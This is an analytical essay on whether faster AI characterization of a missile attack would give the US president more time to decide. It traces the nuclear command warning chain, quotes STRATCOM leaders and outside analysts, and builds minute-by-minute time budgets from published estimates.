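# The argument that faster machine assessment of a missile attack gives leaders more time to decide

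## How a missile warning reaches the president

When sensors detect missiles flying toward the United States, military officers have to work out what the missiles are, where they came from and where they are headed before asking the president whether to respond. Officials at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, and some analysts outside government argue that artificial intelligence can do part of this work faster and so give leaders more time to decide. That depends on which step is the binding constraint, meaning the one step that would give the president more time if it were shortened.

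A missile warning passes through a patchwork of sensors, command posts and communication links that the Pentagon calls nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. By some estimates it has about 250 parts. To see how these parts work together, suppose that one night, with no crisis under way, Russia fires a hundred missiles from its silos at US missile silos on the Great Plains.

### From the sensors to a judgment

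The first sign of a missile attack is the heat from the rockets' exhaust. The US Space Force detects it with the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites whose sensors pick up the exhaust plumes of large rockets as they climb. The satellites watch for launches worldwide from geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Six are in service, and the first of their replacements is due for launch in 2026, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026).

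The satellites send their data to processing stations on the ground, the main one at Buckley in Colorado. The work of the crews there is unusually well documented because STRATCOM released its 2011 instruction on missile warning, partly redacted, under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction closely and notes that a later version may have replaced it. The instruction divides the work into three parts. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means separating launches whose position and heading threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification means sending the result to the command centers, by computer or by voice. The instruction acknowledges that some reports will be wrong and that the potential for them "can never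 be eliminated."

Ground radars provide a second detection later in the flight, once the missiles come within range. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) lists five main sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Their crews track the missiles and estimate where each one came from and where it will land. Sensor fusion combines the satellite and radar reports into one picture of the same event. Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a warning with two sensors that rely on different physical effects, here infrared and radar, because a patch of sunlight that fools an infrared sensor should not also produce a radar track.

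Sources differ on whether two independent systems must detect a threat before an alert goes out. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says they must. According to Knight-Boyle, the warning teams first state their confidence based on whatever data they have, and the president might hear of the attack, or even order a launch, before the radars have provided any data. The official wording is closer to Knight-Boyle's account. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, says that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" but does not require both before anyone is told.

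Reports from the processing stations go at once to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado Springs), STRATCOM's operations center near Omaha, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The handbook divides the official process into four steps. In the first, surveillance, the sensors collect and report events. In the second, correlation, those reports are combined with intelligence. In the third, warning, officers check the automated displays by talking to the sensor sites over a voice link. In the last, assessment, NORAD's commander judges how likely it is that North America is under attack, based on the sensor information and a personal view of whether that information is valid. STRATCOM's commander does the same for missile warnings outside North America, and under the 2011 instruction takes over the assessment if the responsible commander cannot give one.

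Most of the work in these steps is attack characterization, which means determining the number, type, origin, likely targets and arrival times of the detected missiles. For the imagined launch, the result would be something like "about a hundred intercontinental missiles, from these Russian fields, heading for our silos, the first landing at such a minute." The sensor-to-assessment latency is the time from the first sensor report to NORAD's official judgment. Faster machines would shorten this period, and machines already do much of the work in it. Saltini and colleagues write that software in the present system combines the raw feeds and characterizes possible threats, but does not decide on a launch.

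### From the judgment to an order

NORAD passes its assessment up through an emergency conference, a secure call that links the command posts, senior officers and, at the last stage, the president. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that the call normally starts at lower levels, with more senior people joining as the evidence gets stronger. In a surprise attack with a hundred missiles, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon command center would probably bring the president in immediately. The command center contacts the White House Military Office, whose staff find the president and connect the call, while others hurry the president to a bunker, an aircraft or the motorcade.

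Decision time is the interval between the moment the president learns of the attack and the last moment when crews could still carry out an order before impact. Some analysts put it at under ten minutes. Deliberation is the part of that interval the president spends weighing the evidence and the options, rather than getting connected, listening to a briefing or confirming their identity. Officials often prefer the phrase "decision space," which is broader and vaguer because it includes the options open to a leader as well as the time.

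The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on strike options. Planners prepare these years ahead and keep them up to date, and a military aide carries a summary of them in the "football," a briefcase that travels with the president. The summary was once a thick set of war plans, but planners shortened it after Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it quickly. A later aide compared the shorter version to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may ask for a strike that is not among the prepared options, and STRATCOM can put together a small one fairly fast, but no one could design a new plan with hundreds of weapons while Russian missiles were in the air. If the call turns to strike options, the Pentagon command center converts it into a formal decision conference, in which the president selects and authenticates an order.

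The president alone makes the decision. Advisers who manage to join the call may argue, but none has a vote. Blair (2018) stresses in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that even the defense secretary does not confirm the order. General Mark Milley, when chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the chairman is in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

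Lawyers and historians disagree about the source of this authority. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also cites several statutes, including one that lets the president direct civilian agencies to hand nuclear weapons to the military. Knight-Boyle considers it largely a policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. The power was not always so concentrated. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later presidents took back the powers their predecessors had delegated to commanders because, according to Kehler, the risks had come to outweigh the benefits. Delegation had been one way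 to cope with short warning, and ending it left the president alone to decide under that time pressure.

Once the president picks an option, the Pentagon command center asks for proof of identity, and the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit." This code shows only that the speaker is the president. The command centers hold the codes that unlock the weapons, although many people believe the president carries them. Officers there turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, an authentication code and the unlock codes. They broadcast it directly to the crews of the missile silos, submarines and bombers, and no intermediate headquarters has to approve it.

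In the missile fields, each two-person crew opens a safe, compares the code in the message with the one on a sealed card inside, enters the number of the war plan and, at the set time, turns its keys. Five crews watch over a squadron of fifty missiles. Each crew's turn counts as one vote, and two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. No one can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

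If the Russian warheads destroyed the fixed command centers first, two types of aircraft could take over the same work. The E-4B backs up the Pentagon center, and the E-6B backs up STRATCOM's and can itself launch the silo missiles. Both are still flying, and the military is developing replacements. Cortino and Murphy write that one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times. The Department of Defense says instead that one is always ready to take off within minutes, and Knight-Boyle agrees, so this account is safer to rely on.

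### Why there is a deadline

The president would have to decide quickly to use the silo-based missiles before the hundred incoming missiles destroyed them. In principle, a president could instead wait for the warheads to land and answer days later. But silos cannot move, and the enemy knows where they are. The same is true of the main command posts, without which orders may not reach the forces that survive. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. To launch the silo-based missiles in time, the United States has to complete the entire chain, from detecting the first plume to turning the last key, before the warheads land. American officers can speed up their own steps, but they cannot lengthen the attacker's flight time.

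Launch under attack means firing one's own missiles after detecting an enemy launch and before the warheads arrive. Critics usually call it launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, although some commanders used "under attack" only when they had confirmation. The alternative, ride-out, means absorbing the attack before deciding how to respond. This would not necessarily disarm a country, because submarines at sea would probably survive and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and, unlike missiles, turn back. But the country would lose many of its silo-based missiles, and there is some danger that nobody could send orders to the surviving forces.

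Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the mere possibility of a quick launch would make an attack on the American silos "relatively risky and unattractive" for the Soviet Union. Once in office, Brown supported adding launch under attack to the war plan. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, wanted it removed. In a 1979 memorandum, Odom wrote that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack, and that the American missiles would land on empty Soviet silos. The second point also applies to the imagined launch, because the hundred Russian silos that fired are already empty by the time the president hears of it.

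Odom lost, and the option to launch under attack stayed. American governments have insisted on keeping it as a plan that crews rehearse and the president may choose, but have disclaimed any policy that would commit the president to choosing it. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner," while leaving Soviet planners unsure what it would do. A critique from the Carter years accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but held that policy should never require it. Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack in planning but left the silo missiles ready to launch quickly.

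The distinction may be weaker in practice than on paper. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, but that the military never accepted this at the operational level and built a process "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." Blair, a former missile launch officer, agreed and said that exercises under Obama still pressed the president in this way. Defenders of the posture, as reported by the Congressional Research Service, reply that a president can always decline and wait for better information, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Both sides can be right, because the defenders are describing what the president is free to do, while Butler is describing what the procedures push the president to do. The deadline binds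 only a president who wants to keep the prompt option open, but every briefing and checklist in the chain is written for a president who does.

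## Who says automation gives leaders more time, and what exactly they claim

The STRATCOM commanders and outside analysts who propose AI as a way to gain time before that deadline do not all have the same work in mind. In their statements, "more time" can mean at least four things:

- Machines could characterize missiles in flight faster, so that the president hears a firm account of the attack sooner.
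- Planners could prepare strike options faster when the president asks for something new.
- Analysts could give earlier notice that an attack may be coming, before anyone has launched anything.
- Staff could spend less time on routine work, such as sorting intelligence reports or checking which forces are ready.

In the imagined Russian launch, only faster characterization of the attack would let the president learn sooner what is happening. Planners wrote the main options years earlier, and any warning from intelligence would have come before the half-hour began. Cutting routine work might help STRATCOM run better, but it would do little to help a president who is already on the phone.

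### What STRATCOM's commanders have said

In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, General Anthony Cotton (2024), then commander of STRATCOM, said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complicated situations when time is short. He said that AI could process large amounts of data and inform commanders faster, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us."

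Cotton called the benefit "decision advantage," a phrase he used repeatedly without defining it. From the context, it seems to mean knowing more than an adversary and acting on it sooner. He wanted STRATCOM to keep its lead "by enabling faster and better decisions." But a faster decision does not necessarily give leaders more time to deliberate, and may give them less. If a command center takes one minute to do a job that used to take five, it can give the president the other four minutes to decide, or it can ask for the order four minutes earlier. The speech doesn't make clear which of these Cotton wanted.

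Most of the speech dealt with more ordinary problems. STRATCOM's data came in incompatible formats, new systems waited a long time for permission to operate, and staff still typed in much of the data that a machine could transfer. Cotton also asked for research into the risks, including unexpected behavior by AI models and the ways AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly. He did not discuss identifying a group of missiles in flight or working out where it was going.

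Three weeks later, Cotton gave a more concrete example at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he was annoyed that some people had taken the October speech to mean that he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision. He said he was thinking of a president telling STRATCOM what he wants done. At present, the commander might have to ask for "a couple of hours" to work out how to do it. Cotton would much rather say "give me a couple of minutes" and return with some options.

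Cotton was talking about preparing options, and he placed the work in what he called "my planning shop." His example fits a slow crisis in which, say, an enemy has used one nuclear weapon in a regional war and the president wants a limited reply that nobody has planned. The example, in which hours of analysis shrink to minutes, cannot be about missiles in flight, because Russian warheads would land long before a couple of hours had passed. It also doesn't fit the standard response to a surprise attack, for which the options are already in the football.

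A regional crisis may well be the more useful case to prepare for. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, said on a panel after Cotton spoke that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a regional conflict. He considered a massive attack with little or no warning the least likely scenario, though one the United States still had to deter. If Kehler is right, faster planning could give a president most of two hours in the most likely kind of crisis, but it would add nothing to the half-hour that follows a mass launch. Cotton used the two figures to illustrate what he would like and did not report that any system had achieved it.

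The rest of what Cotton said at CSIS was about routine work. STRATCOM collects terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor" because its people cannot get through them. AI could "shave a lot of time off" handling intelligence and surveillance products and tracking the status of US forces. Kari Bingen, the CSIS director interviewing him, called such tasks mundane and labor-intensive, and Cotton agreed that the technology would make them more efficient. Of the four claims, this is probably the easiest to believe and has the least to do with the president.

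Correll has claimed less. In March 2026 he testified in open session beside General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command. In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), Correll does not claim that AI would give leaders more time. When a senator asked about modernizing NC3, Correll described an analytic model that helps the Pentagon choose which capabilities to pay for. He came closest when discussing Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system, where he said engineers were combining data from existing sensors to improve the country's ability "to detect and track any kind of inbound threat." This sensor fusion could also help characterize an attack, but Correll was describing support for missile defense and did not say it would give the president more time.

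Whiting testified that the United States already detects any launch, anywhere in the world, in "near-real time," and passes the information to other commands and ultimately to the president. If so, automation could save little time in detection. Any large saving would have to come from the work that follows, when officers compare reports, interpret them and agree on what to tell the president.

Correll said more about AI in August 2026 in Tampa, at the same annual conference that Cotton had addressed. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he argued that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, which would give intelligence agencies more room to warn leaders. He also said that decision-support tools and wargaming systems could quickly model missions to serve the leadership's objectives. The article paraphrases both claims, so the exact wording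 may not be his. Correll also called for combining data from space-based sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better, and said AI would not replace people for key decisions.

Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) quotes him warning in the same speech that adversaries could use advanced AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks." They could also use it for cyber operations and for disinformation meant to affect government decisions. Even if American machines saved several minutes, an opponent's machines might use up those minutes and leave a president with no more time than before. Faster assessment might still be worth having in that case, but to keep up with the opponent rather than to gain time.

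Correll also spoke of "decision space," but he meant the political freedom to act that hostile influence campaigns try to narrow, which is not the usual sense in discussions of missile warning. A government can lose this freedom over months through deepfakes and false stories, without any missile launch. A promise to expand decision space may therefore mean more minutes to decide, more options or more political freedom.

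Officials have publicly compared hours with minutes for planning, but they do not appear to have published any figure for how much time AI would save in characterizing a missile attack. Neither Cotton nor Correll gave one in these appearances, and neither said how long characterization takes now, which one would need to know to judge any saving. Some of this information is surely classified.

### The case for missiles already in flight

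The fullest public argument about missiles in flight comes from Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer who has also worked at Anduril, a defense technology company. On a panel with Kehler in November 2024, where she was not speaking for the government, she suggested that computers could handle pattern recognition and the search for anomalies while the commander in chief gained "a couple more minutes" to decide.

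Mineiro's mention of a couple of extra minutes for the president is the nearest thing to a figure for time saved in a real attack. It is easy to confuse with Cotton's remark at the same event, where he also mentioned a couple of minutes but meant how long STRATCOM would take to come back with options. Mineiro cited no test or timeline for hers, and it reads more like a figure of speech than an estimate.

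Mineiro developed the argument two months later in a formal debate, published as CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). She spoke for the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its NC3 systems, but told the audience that she was probably exaggerating her position a little for the debate. She would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3, but would not allow automated authority to release nuclear weapons.

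She argued that an intercontinental missile gives the United States about 25 to 30 minutes to respond, "with very little flex," and that people facing such a large decision deserve every second they can get. Because machines are good at recognizing patterns, spotting departures from them and classifying what they find, she said the military should have them process the sensor data, characterize the missiles and work out their flight paths. In her view, this would give the person in charge more time to think about the consequences of striking back.

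Her claim is clear, and it concerns the right part of the process. But it fits a little awkwardly with another of her arguments, that AI is already in use throughout the system. She said that the analytics behind missile warning and the certified systems that assess threats and attacks both use it. Her definition of AI, taken from US law, is broad enough to cover most software that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals people have set. The more AI the warning system already contains, the more of the easy gains in speed the military has already made. Her claim depends on better AI saving still more time, and she did not say how much.

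Chris Andrews, a fellow at the National Defense University who questioned both debaters, saw a big difference between AI and more efficient computing for analyzing data. If faster processors or better links between existing computers would save the same minutes, the argument supports modernizing the warning system but gives little reason to use AI in particular. Mineiro replied that she mostly had "data crunching" in mind, and that she found the case for generative AI in nuclear command weaker.

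Mineiro and Cotton are both optimistic about AI, but they emphasize different uses. Cotton, a serving commander, mainly cited using AI to help planners produce options. Mineiro, an outside analyst, was wary of that use. On the 2024 panel she allowed that AI might help draft courses of action but said that its drafts would not go "into the book," and in the debate she said it could not replace rigorous planning. She wanted AI concentrated early in the process, on notification and characterization, and thought it less suitable closer to the decision to strike back. Cotton was talking about planning, so his authority does not automatically extend to her argument about warning.

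News coverage has tended to treat the claim about extra time and the claim about decision advantage as the same. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on the debate, opens with the idea that algorithms could process intelligence on a possible strike faster and so give the president "precious additional time." It then cites Cotton's October line about decision advantage as if he had been making the same point. But it explains Mineiro's case well, which is that every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves less time for the decision. It also gives a reason to think time could be saved, since military operations centers can be antiquated places where staff enter information by hand or read it aloud over secure phones.

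Mineiro often said that AI belongs "left of launch," by which she most likely meant before any American launch. In missile defense the phrase normally refers to the period before an enemy fires, but nobody can determine a missile's flight path before it takes off, and on the 2024 panel she paired the phrase with "left of response." On that reading her argument is about characterization. If she also meant spotting preparations before the enemy fires, she was making a second claim, closer to Correll's, that would need different evidence.

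Her opponent in the debate, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, agreed that buying time was "an admirable goal" but doubted that leaders could trust the machine's assessment. Neither argued for letting a machine decide.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favors reducing nuclear dangers, has published a more guarded view. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and suggests that advances in AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. A clearer and better-checked report could help a president even with no extra time to decide. This is a more modest claim than saying automation gives leaders more time, but fewer things have to go right for it to be true.

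### The proposal that officials reject

Some people think the shortage of time calls for machines that act on leaders' earlier decisions, rather than machines that help them decide during an attack. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *War on the Rocks* that new weapons were shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They thought the existing system might become too slow. They suggested an American "dead hand," an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses that leaders had chosen in advance.

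The officials quoted here have a similar worry but reject that remedy. Cotton joked at CSIS that STRATCOM had no WOPR and never would, referring to the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. Kehler told the same audience that in the American system people make the decisions and "nothing happens automatically." He contrasted this with Dead Hand, a system Russia is said to have that would supposedly act if an attack destroyed the leadership.

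The disagreement is partly about how little time a president would have. The officials' case for helping a president decide makes sense only if a faster warning system can leave enough time for a real choice, and Lowther and McGiffin feared that it might not.

### The argument in five premises

The version worth testing is Mineiro's, because it is about the minutes after a launch. Put as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

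1. The deadline is fixed for a president who wants to launch the silo-based missiles before the warheads land.
2. Characterization takes up a meaningful share of the time before that deadline, and no other step would fill the minutes that faster characterization frees.
3. Machines can characterize an attack substantially faster than the people and software that do it now.
4. The result is reliable enough that officers and the president do not need to spend the saved minutes rechecking it.
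5. The saved minutes go to deliberation, and the extra deliberation leads to a better decision.

If all five are true, AI would give the president more time in the sense that matters, and the argument needs every one of them. To use invented numbers, suppose officers now take four minutes to characterize the hundred Russian missiles and a new system takes one, freeing three minutes. If the White House needs those three minutes to find the president and connect the call, the president learns of the attack no earlier than before. Now suppose the president is already on the line, but NORAD's commander spends two of the three minutes phoning the radar sites to make sure the machine is right. If the STRATCOM commander uses the remaining minute to explain the strike options more fully, the president may be better informed but has no more time to weigh the choice.

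The proponents support some of these premises much better than others. Mineiro stated the fixed deadline directly, and it is hard to dispute. Machines could plausibly do the tasks she listed faster, though she gave no measurements. She said the military should vet the tools for reliability as thoroughly as possible beforehand, and conceded that finding suitable training data was a serious challenge. She largely assumed that a president with extra minutes would use them to think.

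The second premise has the weakest support. Breaking Defense's summary, that a minute spent working out what is happening is a minute lost to the decision, holds only if everything else is ready and waiting for the characterization to finish. If officers assemble the emergency conference while the analysis is still under way, for example, a faster analysis might only mean that the answer is available before the president is ready for it. None of the proponents quoted here shows that characterization is the step everyone else is waiting for, and the Federation of American Scientists has found that the assumption that AI would save time is untested.

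## Where the minutes go between launch and the last moment to respond

The second premise begins with the claim that characterization takes up a meaningful share of the time before the deadline. The US government does not appear to have published a minute-by-minute schedule that would settle this. According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote a study of launch on warning for the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that it has been impossible to find. In 2018 Congress ordered a new study of ways to give the president more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes the process but leaves some of the operational details to a classified annex.

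The available estimates come from former officers, contractors and outside analysts. They differ, sometimes by a lot, but they are good enough to show roughly how half an hour is used.

### The published figures

Flight time is the least disputed number. Blair and the Congressional Research Service both allow about 30 minutes for a missile from Russia and about 15 for one from a submarine near the coast. The exact time depends on where the launcher is and how steeply the missile climbs. *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a McDonnell Douglas study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated that a Soviet submarine missile on a low, flat path could reach the American silos in 10 to 12 minutes. The Soviet Union had not yet shown that it could fly a missile on such a path.

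Detection takes up to three minutes from launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). Blair wrote in 2018 that the crews must then give a preliminary assessment of whether North America is under attack within three minutes of the first reports from satellites and ground radar. These three minutes are in addition to the time for detection. The Union of Concerned Scientists allows three or four minutes for the assessment, including the time to pass it up the chain of command.

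*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional scene, set in 2028, in which a sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and report it. This does not contradict Blair's three minutes, because the sergeant is one operator at one site, whose report would be only part of what NORAD's commander considers.

These are all times that crews are supposed to meet. Times from real emergencies are harder to find, and the two on record are much longer. *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) quotes Blair's account of the two most frightening American false alarms, in which crews needed eight minutes to sort out the data and cancel the warning. Their superiors considered the delay serious enough to remove them from duty. Two cases are not many, and a real attack might be easier to recognize than a computer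 fault. Still, three minutes is best read as a target that crews have missed when the data were confusing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists says the briefing lasts no more than a minute, and Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the STRATCOM commander might have only 30 seconds to give it.

Once the president has chosen, the remaining steps are mostly mechanical. Blair allowed a few seconds to check the president's code, a couple of minutes to write and send the order, and a little over a minute for the missile crews to finish their checklist. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Falcone and colleagues also use five minutes, which they describe as the planners' minimum. Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allows only two minutes for the silo-based missiles.

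A nearby nuclear explosion could destroy a missile that has just left its silo. The McDonnell Douglas analysts calculated that a Minuteman, the American silo-based missile, was vulnerable during all 175 seconds of powered flight, but that after about 150 seconds it would be far enough away that explosions near the launch area were unlikely to harm it. Adding those two and a half minutes to Blair's five gives seven and a half minutes from the president's order to safety. This agrees well with a 1975 RAND report, summarized by the National Security Archive, that put the time from the president's decision to high altitude at "about seven minutes," although the two estimates are more than forty years apart.

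The McDonnell Douglas analysts assumed a much slower launch, with four minutes for sending the order and eleven for the crews to decode it, check it and fire. The eleven minutes came from Air Force doctrine, which was meant to stop any crew from launching before all the others were ready. Blair, who served in a launch crew in the early 1970s, told the Archive that the eleven-minute figure was a mistake. He said launching took three minutes at most, though eleven may have been the standard in the late 1960s. If he was right, the Air Force had cut about eight minutes from the launch, more than twice what making a three-minute assessment instantaneous could save.

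### A budget for each flight time

These figures fit into a simple formula:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening + briefing + order transmission + launch + safe fly-out)

Convening means finding the president and getting the necessary people onto the emergency conference. Strictly speaking, the president's decision time starts with the news of the attack, so it includes the briefing. The formula subtracts the briefing because Blair's figures for the president's time leave it out. The briefing takes a minute or less, so subtracting it changes the result little.

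The budget below uses the longer figure where a source gives a range or an upper limit. It assumes the steps run one after another and, for now, that convening takes no time.

| Step | Minutes | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | Upper limit from the Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Assessment | 3 | Target for a preliminary judgment, from Blair |
| Convening | 0 | Assumption, to be changed later |
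| Briefing | 1 | Upper limit from the Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Order transmission and launch | 5 | Upper limit from Blair |
| Safe fly-out | 2.5 | Minuteman in 1971, from McDonnell Douglas |
| **Total** | **14.5** | |

In the imagined launch of a hundred Russian missiles with a 30-minute flight time, the president would have 15.5 minutes to decide. The STRATCOM commander would finish the briefing seven minutes after launch, and the president would have to give the order by 22.5 minutes for it to be useful. Assessment would take three minutes, a tenth of the flight time. If it took eight minutes, as in the two false alarms, it would take more than a quarter of the flight time and leave the president 10.5 minutes.

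For a 15-minute flight, the same calculation leaves half a minute between the end of the briefing and the last useful order. If the missile flew a flat path and arrived in 12 minutes, that order would have to go out two and a half minutes before the briefing ended.

The McDonnell Douglas analysts reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They found that with the sensors and procedures of 1971, the first Minuteman could not be ready to launch until 19 minutes after an attack began, even if the country's leaders took no time to decide. Submarine missiles could arrive well before that. Better sensors and faster crews might cut this to 11 minutes, which would still be too slow against a missile on a flat path.

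The submarine missiles of that period were not accurate enough to destroy silos. The analysts worried about pindown, a tactic in which submarine missiles explode one after another high above the missile fields to destroy any American missile launched from them. The Soviet Union would have to keep this up until its heavier land-based missiles arrived to destroy the silos. The analysts thought this would take hundreds of submarine missiles, more than the Soviet navy could have on station for at least the next five years. So 30 minutes was the more realistic deadline for the silos. The 15-minute deadline mattered more for Washington, the bomber bases and the command posts, which are easier to destroy.

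### Why most estimates are shorter

Few analysts think the president would have 15 minutes. Blair wrote in a 2018 article that the president might have to "deliberate and decide" in six minutes or less. In a Japan Times account of a hypothetical Russian attack, with a hundred missiles fired while the president is asleep, he gives at most ten. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016) introduced an illustrated timeline by Lewis and Dave Schmerler with a figure of four minutes. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, gives no number and writes that the president would have "only a few moments."

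Some estimates are longer. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Brown both say at most 12 minutes, and the Union adds that it would probably be much less. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* gives the widest range, from zero to 20 minutes. Officials in the 1960s and early 1970s were more relaxed about the time available. In 1961 Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference, send the order and launch the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. In 1970 a naval officer told a government advisory committee that the president would have about 20 minutes to decide on a launch. In 1971 the McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed 15 minutes just for sending and carrying out the order, which fits poorly with both estimates.

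The formula can also be used to work out how long everything before the briefing must take for an analyst's estimate of the president's decision time to be right. Sending the order, launching the missiles and getting them to safety takes 7.5 minutes, and the briefing takes one, which leaves 21.5 minutes of a 30-minute flight. Subtracting the analyst's estimate from 21.5 gives the time for the steps before the briefing.

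| Source | President's time (minutes) | Implied time from launch to briefing (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 2–3 at best | 18.5–19.5 or more |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 4 | 17.5 |
| Blair | 6 or less | 15.5 or more |
| Blair in The Japan Times | 10 at most | 11.5 or more |
| Union of Concerned Scientists; Brown | 12 at most | 9.5 or more |
| War on the Rocks | 0–20 | 1.5–21.5 |

Detection and a preliminary assessment take six minutes if everyone meets the targets. The Union's estimate that the president has twelve minutes to decide fits this fairly well. It leaves about three minutes for senior officers to confer before they call the president, a step the Union mentions but gives no duration for. The 20-minute estimate looks too high, because the crews would have to detect and assess the missiles in a minute and a half. The six-minute estimate leaves nine and a half minutes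 unaccounted for, and Lewis's leaves more than twelve.

Convening the leaders could account for much of this. The budget includes no time for it, but the McDonnell Douglas analysts said that assembling the leaders and letting them absorb the situation was the most important delay and the hardest to predict. The assessment might also take longer than three minutes. Blair's figure is for a preliminary judgment, and officers who want a firmer one may have to wait for the ground radars to detect the missiles. If the data are confusing, the crews might need eight minutes again.

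Alternatively, the real deadline may come before the silos are due to be hit. Suppose Russia also fires a submarine missile at Washington that arrives in 15 minutes. The president's order would have to leave the Pentagon before then, but the crews on the Great Plains could turn their keys afterward. Allowing three minutes for detection, three for assessment, one for the briefing and two for sending the order leaves exactly six minutes. Blair does not say that his figure comes from a sum like this, and the match may be a coincidence, since the sum again includes no time for convening. But it shows how a president could have six minutes even though the missiles heading for the silos take 30. The Congressional Research Service likewise considers damage to the command system a more important reason for haste than damage to the weapons.

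Planners might also leave a margin in case something goes wrong, so that the last American missile is due to reach safety some time before the first Russian warhead lands.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Brown subtracts two minutes for launching silo-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves between 18 and 28 minutes for warning and decision together. The 18-minute figure is too low for this purpose, because American submarines at sea are not in danger from the incoming warheads and do not have to fire before those land. Falcone and colleagues subtract only their five-minute launch sequence, which leaves 25 minutes for detection, assessment, reaching the president and the decision. A president would have only part of these totals to think, although they could easily be misquoted as thinking time.

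The lower estimates are also not fully independent of one another. Brown takes the twelve-minute figure from a 2012 report by Global Zero, a group co-founded by Blair that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and the Union of Concerned Scientists cites a later report by the same group. Blair is also von Hippel's source for the eight-minute delays, and von Hippel relies on a similar picture in *The Author Responds* (2024), which gives the president less than ten minutes. Blair knew the system from the inside and may well have been right. But several of these writers want to end launch under attack, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate calculations would be.

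How much time AI could save depends on what takes up the part of the missile's flight that the president doesn't have for deciding. Lewis writes that this time goes to establishing that an attack is under way, including ruling out a false alarm, and to leaving enough time for the launch. If most of the 18 or 19 minutes before the briefing went to analyzing sensor data, characterization would take up well over half of the flight, and AI could save a lot of time. It could save little if the analysis takes three minutes and most of the rest goes to finding people and talking to them. The president's window could be short in either case, so its length alone doesn't show how much time AI could save.

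### What two minutes are worth

Suppose a machine cuts the assessment from three minutes to one, and the president gets both saved minutes. A president with 15.5 minutes would then have 17.5, an increase of about 13 percent. The gain would be a third with Blair's six minutes and two-thirds with Lewis's three. In the 15-minute budget, the president's time would increase from half a minute to two and a half.

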